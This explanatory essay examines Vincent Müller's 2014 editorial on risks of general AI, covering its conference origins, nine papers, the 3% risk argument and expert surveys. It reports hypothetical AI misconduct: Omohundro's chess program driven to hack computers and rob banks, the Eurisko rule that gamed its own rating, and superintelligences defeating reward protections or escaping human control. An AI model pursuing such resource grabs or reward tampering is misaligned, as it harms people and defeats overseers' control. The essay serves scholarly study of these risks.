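# Vincent C. Müller's Editorial for the 2014 Journal Issue "Risks of General Artificial Intelligence"

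## The Oxford conference and the choice of papers

In June 2014 the philosopher Vincent C. Müller published *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, a five-page editorial that opens a special issue of the Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence (JETAI). The nine papers that follow discuss the dangers of a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's, or broader, and ways to make such a machine safe. Müller spends much of the editorial on routine matters. He thanks the hosts of the conference the papers came from, gives the numbers of submissions and acceptances, and summarizes each paper in a sentence or two. The editorial is more interesting for his argument that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies research into the risk, and for his question, two pages later, of whether anyone can yet do that research rigorously.

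Müller listed his affiliations on the editorial as Anatolia College in Thessaloniki, Greece, and the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that worked on long-term threats to humanity. JETAI, which Taylor & Francis publishes six times a year, is an AI journal rather than a philosophy journal.

The papers came out of a meeting between Oxford's risk researchers and a small group of AI researchers who wanted to return to their field's original aim. AI began in the 1950s as an attempt to build thinking machines. That proved hard, and by 2012 most of the field had long since turned to "narrow" AI, meaning systems for one specific, tightly bounded task. The group called its goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can deal with a wide range of tasks at about the human level or above. According to PhilEvents'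 *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, the group's yearly conference was the only major series devoted wholly to creating such systems. Müller reports, without endorsing it, the group's view that the original vision was a fine one, that the time is ripe for it, and that existing approaches are in principle enough to achieve it in the foreseeable future.

AGI-12 took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, from 8 to 11 December 2012. On its last two days, the Future of Humanity Institute ran a second conference at the college, "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI-Impacts), which it billed as the first on its subject. AGI-12 continued in the mornings with tutorials and a neuroscience session, and AGI-Impacts ran in the afternoons. Bostrom and Müller were the academic organisers of AGI-Impacts, and their colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the practical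 organisation.

Müller thanks the AGI community for its openness to questions of security. Its members had initiated the link between the two events, and the vast majority of AGI-12's roughly 150 participants also attended AGI-Impacts. The turnout is weak evidence of concern, since PhilEvents lists free admission to AGI-Impacts for everyone who had registered for AGI-12. The initiative is stronger evidence, because people who were trying to build AGI had sought out the researchers who worried about it.

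In its *Call for Papers*, the Future of Humanity Institute asked how to predict the impact of superintelligent machines, which greatly exceed human performance in nearly all domains. The organisers also asked which lines of research people should avoid, whether there could be methods of controlling AGI that lead to "implementable security protocols", and how to ensure scientific rigour "in this non-experimental academic field". Müller returned to the concern about rigour at the end of the editorial.

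The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a $1,000 prize for the best paper on AGI safety at either conference. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, reports that it went to Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors". The paper is not in the JETAI issue because it was on the programme of AGI-12, whose proceedings Springer was to publish as a book.

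### From 39 submissions to nine papers

Authors initially had to submit only an abstract of about 400 to 800 words, due by 31 August 2012. The organisers promised an answer by 30 September. Müller reports 39 submissions by the deadline, of which the organisers accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review, in which referees and authors do not learn each other's identities.

The referees appear to have judged abstracts at this stage, not finished papers. The official event page, Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*, leaves a little doubt because it lists a deadline for "paper submissions", but the submission it describes is the same short abstract as in the call. The dates on the papers remove most of that doubt. JETAI received *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), on 28 March 2013, and Yampolskiy's *Utility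 function security in artificially intelligent agents* on 7 April, both about half a year after the date the organisers had promised for their decisions.

This limits what a reader can conclude from the 28%. A referee can see from 800 words whether an author has a question worth asking, knows the earlier work and has some idea of the answer. But nobody can check a formal proof, a set of case studies or a long philosophical argument at that length, and most of the papers in the issue depend on one of these. Blinding guards against favouritism only if the referees cannot guess who the author is, and in a community this small they may sometimes have guessed right.

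The two keynote speakers were selected separately from the contributed papers. Omohundro (2012), in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, mentions the organisers' invitation to speak, and the figures for double-blind review cover only the 11 contributed papers. The other keynote speaker, the security expert Bruce Schneier, presented the theory of his book *Liars and Outliers*, that security has to become a wider discipline based on establishing and maintaining trust.

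The 11 contributions that had passed double-blind review and the keynotes by Omohundro and Schneier made 13 in total. Nine reached Müller in time and passed what he calls "a further review by the editor". Omohundro's keynote and eight of the 11 reviewed contributions became papers in the issue, but Schneier's keynote did not. Müller does not say how many of the four missing contributions he rejected and how many did not arrive in time, so one cannot say how strict his review was.

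Sandberg (2012), in *Volunteers for AGI12?*, a message written a few weeks before the conference, lists Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson among those presenting papers, but neither has a paper in the issue. They may simply not have submitted one. Shulman's talk, judging by its title in *[Link] 2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, was about whether untrustworthy human brain emulations could be used to make trustworthy ones.

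Müller's own review included a check with automated plagiarism software, which he found "very useful to catch sloppy referencing and self-plagiarism/recycling". Such software compares a manuscript's wording with that of existing texts, so it can find copied paragraphs but not bad arguments or old ideas in new words.

It is unclear whether anyone other than Müller refereed the full papers. JETAI accepted the paper by Armstrong and colleagues four weeks after receiving it, and Yampolskiy's after nine weeks. An outside referee could have reviewed either paper in that time, but Müller doesn't mention one in the editorial. In *AI prediction case study 1*, Armstrong explains that "sharp deadlines" had kept him and his co-authors from posting their paper online for comments before they submitted it. Readers can be confident that an editor who knew the subject read the finished papers and thought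 them fit to print, though there may have been more checking.

Three of the five organisers named in the Future of Humanity Institute's call also have papers in the issue. Stuart Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote one with Kaj Sotala, and Anders Sandberg wrote another alone. Müller also names Armstrong and Sandberg as members of the programme committee, the body that normally arranges or carries out the reviewing. Small academic conferences often include work by their own organisers, and the usual safeguard is to keep authors away from any decision on their own submissions. Müller does not describe how the organisers handled these two papers, and nothing suggests that they handled them improperly.

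In February 2013, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro 2013) still gave the issue's title as "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". Müller explains that the submissions had focused more on risks than on general impacts, so he and his colleagues dropped the word "impacts". By risk he mainly means that humans might lose control of their fate. The call had asked about the effects of AGI on the world in general, so the narrower title does reflect what authors chose to write about. But it doesn't show how the benefits and harms of AGI compare, because a conference with "risks" in its name, at an institute known for studying them, was always likely to draw authors interested in risks.

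### What the nine papers argue

Müller goes through the papers in the order JETAI printed them. The first states the problem, the next two are about prediction, five discuss how to make general AI safe or ethical, and the last covers the special case of copying a brain.

Omohundro's paper is the one that states the problem. In the abstract of *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), he argues that designers have good reason to build systems that act approximately rationally, and that rational systems share drives to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient. Müller picks out the example of a chess program. It has no hostile purpose, but it acquires a motive to break into computers and rob banks because more computing power and money would help it win. Omohundro's remedy, which he calls the "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", is to start with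 limited systems whose safety can be proved mathematically and work from there towards more powerful ones, with high confidence of safety at each stage.

Armstrong and colleagues ask how far anyone should trust predictions about AI. They sort such predictions into four types (dates and outcomes, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field) and then examine five famous cases: the proposal for the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, and an earlier paper by Omohundro on the drives of AI systems. Müller summarises the predictions as poor, especially the optimistic ones, but Armstrong and colleagues reach more mixed verdicts. They find Dreyfus "very prescient" and Kurzweil's forecasts surprisingly good, though they consider Kurzweil's assessment of his own record very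 inaccurate. The Dartmouth proposal was wildly wrong, but it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. They value Omohundro's paper more as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must. They rate expert judgement about when AI will arrive as poor, without reservation.

The other paper on prediction is by Ted Goertzel, a professor of sociology at Rutgers University according to Hachette Book Group's *Ted Goertzel*. According to Müller, Goertzel argues that most progress so far has come from narrow AI, but that for at least the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years, AI will depend increasingly on contributions from "strong" AI, the attempt at general intelligence. The journal abstract of Goertzel's *The path to more general artificial intelligence* (2014) has a different emphasis. In it, he compares six areas of applied AI, including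 heart pacemakers, which is a small sample for a 25-year forecast, and concludes that the next period "will require a merging of narrow-AI and strong-AI approaches". Müller's summary is not a mistake, because Goertzel has also used that wording, but someone who read only the editorial might expect strong AI to replace narrow AI rather than merge with it.

The group on safety and ethics opens with Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, a sceptical paper on the project of building moral constraints into intelligent systems. Brundage accepts that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more probable in some situations, but denies that it can guarantee such behaviour. Müller traces the limits to the nature of ethics itself. Brundage gives two further reasons, the computational limits of any real agent and the complexity of the world. He adds that even a complete technical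 solution would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society.

Roman Yampolskiy writes about machines that cheat to increase their own reward. This is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain pressed a lever for pleasure until they died, neglecting food and water. His software example is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could change its own rules. One rule did nothing except find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Lenat responded by putting the reward code where Eurisko could not alter it. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but to backfire with superintelligent ones, which could break the protection or influence the people who installed it. He concludes that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving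 systems above a certain capacity.

Two more papers in this group propose designs. Ben Goertzel, who also introduced AGI-12, describes an architecture called GOLEM. He argues that it may be able to keep its initial benevolent goals while it learns and becomes more intelligent. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov work with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns from rewards in an unknown environment. They would replace the rewards with values that the agent learns from more "mature" systems.

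András Kornai takes the opposite side from Brundage. He starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to the freedom and well-being that action requires, and cannot without contradiction deny the same right to other agents. Kornai reasons that an AGI would have at least as much autonomy and rationality as humans, so any moral obligation the argument establishes for humans would also apply to an AGI. Müller writes that the argument "shows" how an agent of this kind will necessarily come to understand what is moral. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) writes that the conclusion holds "provided Gewirth's argument can be formally shown to be conclusive", a condition that Müller's summary leaves out. Kornai also concludes that the argument would compel AGIs to behave morally, whereas Müller mentions only understanding. An agent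 might understand what is moral and still not do it, so Müller's version would offer less protection than Kornai's even if the condition held.

The last paper in the issue is Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Whole brain emulation is the attempt to achieve intelligence in software by copying the function of a biological nervous system, and researchers would presumably try it on laboratory animals before people. Sandberg treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people may treat them. He then discusses the development and use of human emulations. Unlike the rest of the issue, his paper is partly about harm that people might do to the software.

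The organisers had planned the issue for 2013. Eight of the papers appeared online in April 2014 and Kornai's followed in May, according to JETAI's contents page, *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The editorial came last, on 24 June. On 16 September the journal published a corrigendum, or list of corrections, which the contents page links to the editorial, Sandberg's paper and the paper by Armstrong and colleagues. The corrected editorial carries a notice of the change but no description of the errors. It still has two small errors: Müller calls Brundage's paper the fifth, though it is the fourth, and misspells Rodionov's name in his summary.

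## What the editorial means by risk, and why it calls for research

*Risks of general artificial intelligence* does not formally define risk. Müller comes closest when he says that high-level AI would greatly affect people, above all their ability "to control their fate on Earth", and that "this loss of control" is a significant risk, perhaps an existential one. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally lasting loss of humanity's prospects. Müller treats an effect on control as a loss of control, but that step needs a separate argument, because an AI that found cures for diseases would give people more control over their fate.

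He also doesn't say whether losing control is itself the harm or only makes other harms possible. The difference would matter if machines ran the world well and kept everyone healthy but never let people overrule them. Humanity would have suffered a great loss if control matters for its own sake, but no harm yet if it matters only as a protection against extinction or misery. In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the extended editorial for the book version of the issue, Müller (2016) writes of the risk that "the machines take over", which fits both readings.

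Much of what people now call AI risk falls outside this definition. When a criminal uses AI to commit fraud, a human still controls the machine. When AI puts people out of work, a government can still tax, restrict or ban it. The boundary is less clear if a few people use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else, because most people would then have lost control of their fate, but to other people. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and concentration of power was among the worries the interviewees raised most often. Müller is writing about machines that surpass humans, so he probably did not have this case in mind.

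Müller accepts that a superintelligence could be a risk even if it is not an agent, meaning that it does not pursue goals by acting in the world. Such a system fits his definition of risk, which depends on what happens to people and not on the machine's goals. Governments might, for example, come to rely on a system that only answers questions, until no official could check its answers or manage without them. The usual account of the danger, in which a machine seizes resources to serve its goals, would not explain this case, and Müller asks what anyone really knows about a superintelligence of this kind.

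Sandberg's paper on brain emulations fits Müller's definition of risk less well. If an emulated animal suffered, humans would still have full control, so that harm is not a risk in his sense. The title of the issue therefore covers more than his definition does.

### From human-level AI to a loss of control

Müller's case for research takes up only a few paragraphs. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The human level of intelligence is nothing special, and much higher levels are possible.
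2. AI development seems to be accelerating, and intelligent machines would accelerate it further.
3. AI of this kind would threaten humans' control over their fate.
4. The stakes may be as high as human extinction.
5. When the stakes are that high, even a 3% chance is enough to justify research.

Müller supports the claim about human intelligence by saying that it is easy to imagine agents vastly superior to people. This is weak support, since people can also imagine travelling faster than light. A better reason is that human ability was not a limit in chess, where machines passed the best human players and kept improving. The critics dispute whether the same holds for intelligence in general. In a chapter of the 2016 book, Bishop argues that machines will lack conscious feeling, understanding and insight, and so will never reach the abilities in question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus,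 whose criticism of AI had been found prescient by Armstrong and colleagues, compared optimism about AI to a claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Müller responds to Dreyfus with Bostrom's remark that AI is not impossible just because some people predicted it too early. This addresses an objection based on the field's poor record, but not Dreyfus's point that early success may reveal little about how far there is to go. The strength of Bishop's objection depends on how closely ability is linked to consciousness. A machine that outdid people at research, planning and persuasion could threaten their control whether or not it was conscious.

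The step about acceleration contains two claims. The first is that AI development is accelerating. Müller says that there "seem to be reasons" to think so, but doesn't list them. The second, that intelligent machines would speed it up further, has a clearer mechanism, which *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes. If people can build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, that machine could build a more intelligent one, which could build a better one still. Müller calls this the "argument from acceleration", citing a 2012 book edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. Its conclusion is only that some disruptive change will occur. Müller also quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control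 it.

Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how hard each further step is. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of improvements would fit into two years. If each instead takes twice as long, because the easy gains come first, ten improvements would take more than a thousand years. Müller offers no evidence about which pattern is more likely.

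The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes bottlenecks in AI research. Researchers must manage ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. In a pilot study it describes, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two in the next few years, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, though 20 of their 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

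By July 2026 many people inside those companies considered the matter urgent. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. This warning combines Müller's concerns about acceleration and loss of control.

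The argument could hold without acceleration, since steady progress would also eventually take AI past the human level if nothing stops it there. Acceleration mainly affects how much warning people would have. In 2016 Müller added that, "if one thinks of intelligence as a quantifiable unit", AI will progress past the small range that human intelligence occupies, although he doubts in both texts that intelligence is so simple.

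Müller gives the least support to the claim that such AI would threaten human control. He refers readers to a survey of the literature by Sotala and Yampolskiy, and otherwise relies on papers such as Omohundro's, which gives the example of a chess program that has reason to rob banks. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, makes an objection to Bostrom that also applies here. Even if people could do little to stop a superintelligence with the goal of making humanity extinct, it does not follow that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal.

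Agar accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, but he thinks it rational to expect a solution. He compares the problem to making a longer-lasting battery for electric cars, for which engineers know roughly where the answer will come from, rather than to bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus by time travel, which nobody has any idea how to do. His main reason is that agency comes in degrees. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects machines to acquire agency gradually, which would protect people from unfriendly AI.

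AI has since gained agency by degrees, much as Agar expected, but not obviously safely. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the signatory Dawn Song writes that AI agents can now discover and exploit weaknesses in real software. The battery comparison also helps Müller more than it hurts him, because batteries improve when engineers work on them, and somebody likewise has to look for a solution to the control problem. Agar argues against the proposal to delay AI, while Müller asks only for research.

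### A 3% chance and a plane

Müller says the discussion of risk does not depend on AGI being on track to succeed. It becomes more urgent if success is a "non-negligible possibility in the coming decades", and more urgent still if the stakes are high. If the stakes include extinction, he writes, "even a fairly small possibility (say, 3%)" is entirely sufficient to motivate research. He notes that a 3% chance of a plane crashing would be reason enough to get off, and that scientific or philosophical research usually has much less at stake.

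In 2014, Müller did not specify what had a 3% chance of happening. The preceding sentences discuss both the chance that AGI succeeds and the possibility of extinction. These probabilities can differ. If AGI had a 3% chance of arriving, and one arrival in ten would end in disaster, the chance of disaster would be 0.3%. The plane comparison suggests that he meant the chance of disaster, and he made this explicit in 2016 by writing of a possibility "of a disastrous outcome (say, 3%)". He still gave no time frame for the disaster. The word "say" marks the figure as an example, and he cites no source for it.

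Later estimates suggest that his example was not exaggerated. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid, that by 2100 an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period.

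However, such estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked. A 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events to compare, the estimate was 750,000 times lower, or one in 15 million. Müller's argument is easy to accept if the risk is 5%, but much harder to accept if it is that low.

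The plane example illustrates well that people rightly act on small chances of disaster, but it is misleading as an argument for research. Leaving a plane delays the passenger by a few hours and removes the danger completely. Research into AI risk is fairly cheap, but it may not reduce the danger at all. It is more like asking a mechanic to inspect the plane, which helps only if the mechanic can find the fault and the airline will listen. The equivalent of getting off would be to stop building AI. Support for something like that has grown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

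A simple calculation shows what is missing from Müller's argument. The 3% is his, and the other percentages are invented for illustration.

*Expected lives saved = chance of disaster × share of that chance which research removes × lives at stake*

With a 3% chance of a disaster that would kill all of roughly 8 billion people, the result depends on the middle term:

- If research removed the whole risk, as leaving the plane does, it would save 240 million lives on average.
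- If it removed 1% of the risk, it would save 2.4 million.
- If it removed a thousandth of 1%, it would save 2,400.
- If it removed none, it would save nobody, however high the stakes.

The result could also be negative, if the research gave people false confidence or helped someone build dangerous AI sooner. Counting future generations would increase all the other figures but leave the zero unchanged. So the 3% is not "entirely sufficient" by itself. Müller must also assume that research has some real chance of helping. This assumption is modest, because even a very small effect would matter a good deal, but his own doubts about whether rigorous work is possible bear directly on it.

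Agar's warning against letting "very improbable negative outcomes" delay the benefits of AI applies less here, because an outcome with a 3% chance is not very improbable and research need not delay those benefits. The warning would matter more if the research led to a call for a pause. Müller wrote in 2016 that superintelligence would probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad for humanity. If so, a delay could postpone very large benefits.

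### The survey behind the 2050 date

To show that high-level AI is a live possibility, Müller reports that "technical experts" put its probability above 50% by 2050. The figure comes from the questionnaire that he and Bostrom sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013:

- **PT-AI:** participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most were theorists.
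- **AGI:** participants in AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts in Oxford.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search.

The people at the Oxford conference were therefore one of the four groups polled. Müller and Bostrom announced the poll at the meeting and ran it about ten days later. They count 111 participants, fewer than the roughly 150 given in the editorial.

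The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". Later, supposing that HLMI will exist at some point, they divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

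| Group | Answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

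The years are medians that exclude respondents who answered "never" (4% for the 50% mark and 16.5% for the 90% mark). The outcome figures are means, and the overall 31% combines 13% for "on balance bad" with 18% for "extremely bad". Most respondents did not expect a sudden explosion. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

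Müller's one-sentence summary in the editorial overstates the result. He describes HLMI as surpassing human ability "in nearly all respects", but the questionnaire defined it only as typical human performance in most professions. He also calls the respondents "technical experts", which is a loose description because they included the Thessaloniki theorists. In the two groups that Müller and Bostrom call technical, the Greek association and the most cited authors, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2050, not a higher one.

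Selection is a bigger problem. The Oxford group supplied 42% of the answers, and the Oxford and Thessaloniki groups together supplied two thirds. Müller and Bostrom describe the AGI participants as committed to a return to general intelligence, so they are likely to think the goal achievable. The conference groups were also much more worried than the other two. In a more recent example of how far an audience can differ from a profession, people who had chosen to attend the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at about 50% on average before it began. The wording and date differed from those of the researchers' survey, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

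People also chose whether to answer. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out whether sceptics were staying away, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups who had not replied and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the Thessaloniki group expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence of bias, but the check was unlikely to detect any because 25 of the 28 still had not answered.

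They aimed to "gauge the perception" rather than produce well-founded predictions, and they noted that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead whatever the date. Their own overall median, 2040, was about 27 years ahead. On whether such estimates can be trusted, Müller's 2014 editorial refers readers to Armstrong and colleagues, who rate expert judgement on this question as poor in their paper in the same issue. He dropped that reference from the sentence in 2016, though the book also includes the paper.

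Later surveys covered more demanding kinds of AI. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about HLMI, which it defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median date differed by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead, although the two descriptions sound similar.

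The newest comparable survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May 2026. It asked when most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050, which together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. This is lower than the figure Müller reported, but the survey described a system well above the "typical human" level in his questionnaire.

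The 2026 panel may have been too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours. Experts do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one-year forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Nobody has a comparable record on AGI because it can arrive only once.

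Müller's argument requires only a serious possibility of high-level AI within decades, not an accurate date. The answers from all four groups in his poll supported this possibility, including the two groups not drawn from his own conferences. Müller and Bostrom also make the argument without probabilities. They know of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity, so they conclude that people should investigate the risks before such systems exist.

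## The editorial's doubts about singularity, goals and intelligence

Müller closes the editorial with two notes of his own, one on terminology and one on method. He asks what exactly people would be studying if they studied the risk of general AI. Most of his questions are older than the field. Philosophers had argued for decades about whether a machine could understand or want anything, or be intelligent in the way people are, and Müller thinks their arguments bear on what anyone can say about a superintelligence.

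### "Singularity"

The singularity is a supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes very rapid. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller calls the word "pretty much discredited in academic circles", except for a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers and the debate that followed it. As evidence, he notes that none of the issue's authors uses the word for the future of AI, and that only one submission had it in the title or subtitle. People preferred more specific terms, such as "intelligence explosion" or "superintelligence".

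This is thin evidence, because authors often adopt the vocabulary of the call for papers they are answering, and this call, as Müller quotes it, mentions "superintelligent machines" but no singularity. Müller also relies on a book with the word in its title, *Singularity Hypotheses* by Eden and colleagues, which the academic publisher Springer had brought out only two years earlier. He cites it for the argument from acceleration and again as an example of the "vitriolic exchanges" that the subject provokes.

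His objection to what the word "singularity" had come to stand for is more persuasive. He writes that the word is on its way to becoming "the trademark of a particular ideology, without academic credentials". He associates it with techno-optimism, with transhumanism (the hope that technology will take humanity beyond its present biology) and with Kurzweil's forecasts, which he says equate intelligence with computing power and so ignore the difficulties and risks of AI. He also notes that the Singularity Institute, which had offered the safety prize at Oxford, had changed its name.

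Two years earlier, in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2012) had referred to the "now acceptable notion" of a "singular" event in which machines surpass human intelligence. The two statements are compatible if the idea had become respectable but the word had not. In that case, the word's bad reputation is not evidence that the event won't happen.

Müller himself kept using the word "singularity". In 2016 he repeated that it was discredited, adding that Bishop, the only contributor to the book who used it, was critical of the notion. Then in 2020 he made "Singularity" a section heading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. According to his list of works, *Publications*, a 2021 survey article also has a section on the singularity, and a 2022 paper he wrote with Michael Cannon calls one of its premises the "singularity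 claim". When he revised the Stanford entry in early 2026, he moved the word down to a subsection under the heading "Superintelligence & Existential Risk". Other academics kept the word too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, has a section on "Singularity and Value Alignment".

He also became more sympathetic to Kurzweil's view. In 2020 he still saw "obvious weaknesses" in identifying intelligence with processing power, but he attributed most progress in AI to faster processors, larger storage and higher investment. He agreed with Kurzweil that people underestimate repeated doubling. If someone's first step were one metre long and each step were twice the length of the last, 30 steps would be enough to reach the Moon. In the 2026 revision he adds that computing power has grown faster since about 2010 than Kurzweil predicted.

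Outside universities, the word "singularity" came back into fashion. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, began *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reports that people hotly debated the claim on social media. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that by July 2026 Altman was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk had posted much the same.

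Kurzweil used "singularity" for an unmistakable break after which nobody could predict technological progress, while Altman uses it for a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people could then treat each new AI ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. This makes Altman's claim very hard to test and supports Müller's preference for more specific terms. Altman's expectation that superintelligence will be "awesome for the world" also fits the optimism Müller had complained about, though Musk, who has warned about AI for years, fits it less well. Müller was right that the word often expresses an outlook more than a theory, but he was too quick to dismiss it as an academic term, as his own later headings show.

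### Whether a machine can have goals

The note on method begins with the difficulty of controlling general AI before anyone knows what form it will take. Müller lists the usual proposals: making a superintelligence "friendly", with goals that are good for humans; controlling it or keeping it in a "box", cut off from the outside world; or trusting that anything so intelligent would already be good, as Kornai's argument implies. He objects that all of these assume an agent with goals, "rather like us". That is true of friendliness and goodness, but less clearly of boxing, since laboratories also confine viruses, which have no goals.

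Müller can conceive of a superintelligence with no goals at all, or with no individuality, perhaps because it lacks consciousness, desires or a body. He also asks whether the usual picture of an agent is consistent, and whether anything can have goals, "rather than just a technical 'utility function'", without being able to feel pain and pleasure. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and a system that uses one picks the action with the highest expected number. For example, a chess program that gives a win 1 and a loss 0 will choose moves that make a win likely, but presumably it doesn't mind losing. Müller is asking whether such a program really has the goal of winning.

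If having goals requires feelings, Müller writes, then an agent with goals is also a "moral patient", a being that people have to treat ethically. The reasoning seems to be that an agent has a goal only if something matters to it, that things matter only to beings with feelings, and that beings with feelings deserve moral concern. Müller does not defend these steps, and the second is doubtful, because someone who had lost all capacity for pleasure and pain might still try to keep a promise.

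If the argument works, anyone trying to make AI safe faces a problem. Either a superintelligence has no goals, so nobody can make its goals friendly, or it has feelings, so locking it in a box might wrong it. Sandberg's concern for emulated animals would then extend to every AI with goals.

In 2016 Müller kept the question but left out the conclusion about moral patients. In *Philosophy of AI*, a 2025 chapter, he still calls it an open question whether a nonliving system can have "real goals", meaning goals that have value for the system itself and that it recognises as important after reflection. He is more definite about existing machines, concluding in a 2021 paper that robot rights are not an issue now, partly because a real AI system typically contains no individual that could have them.

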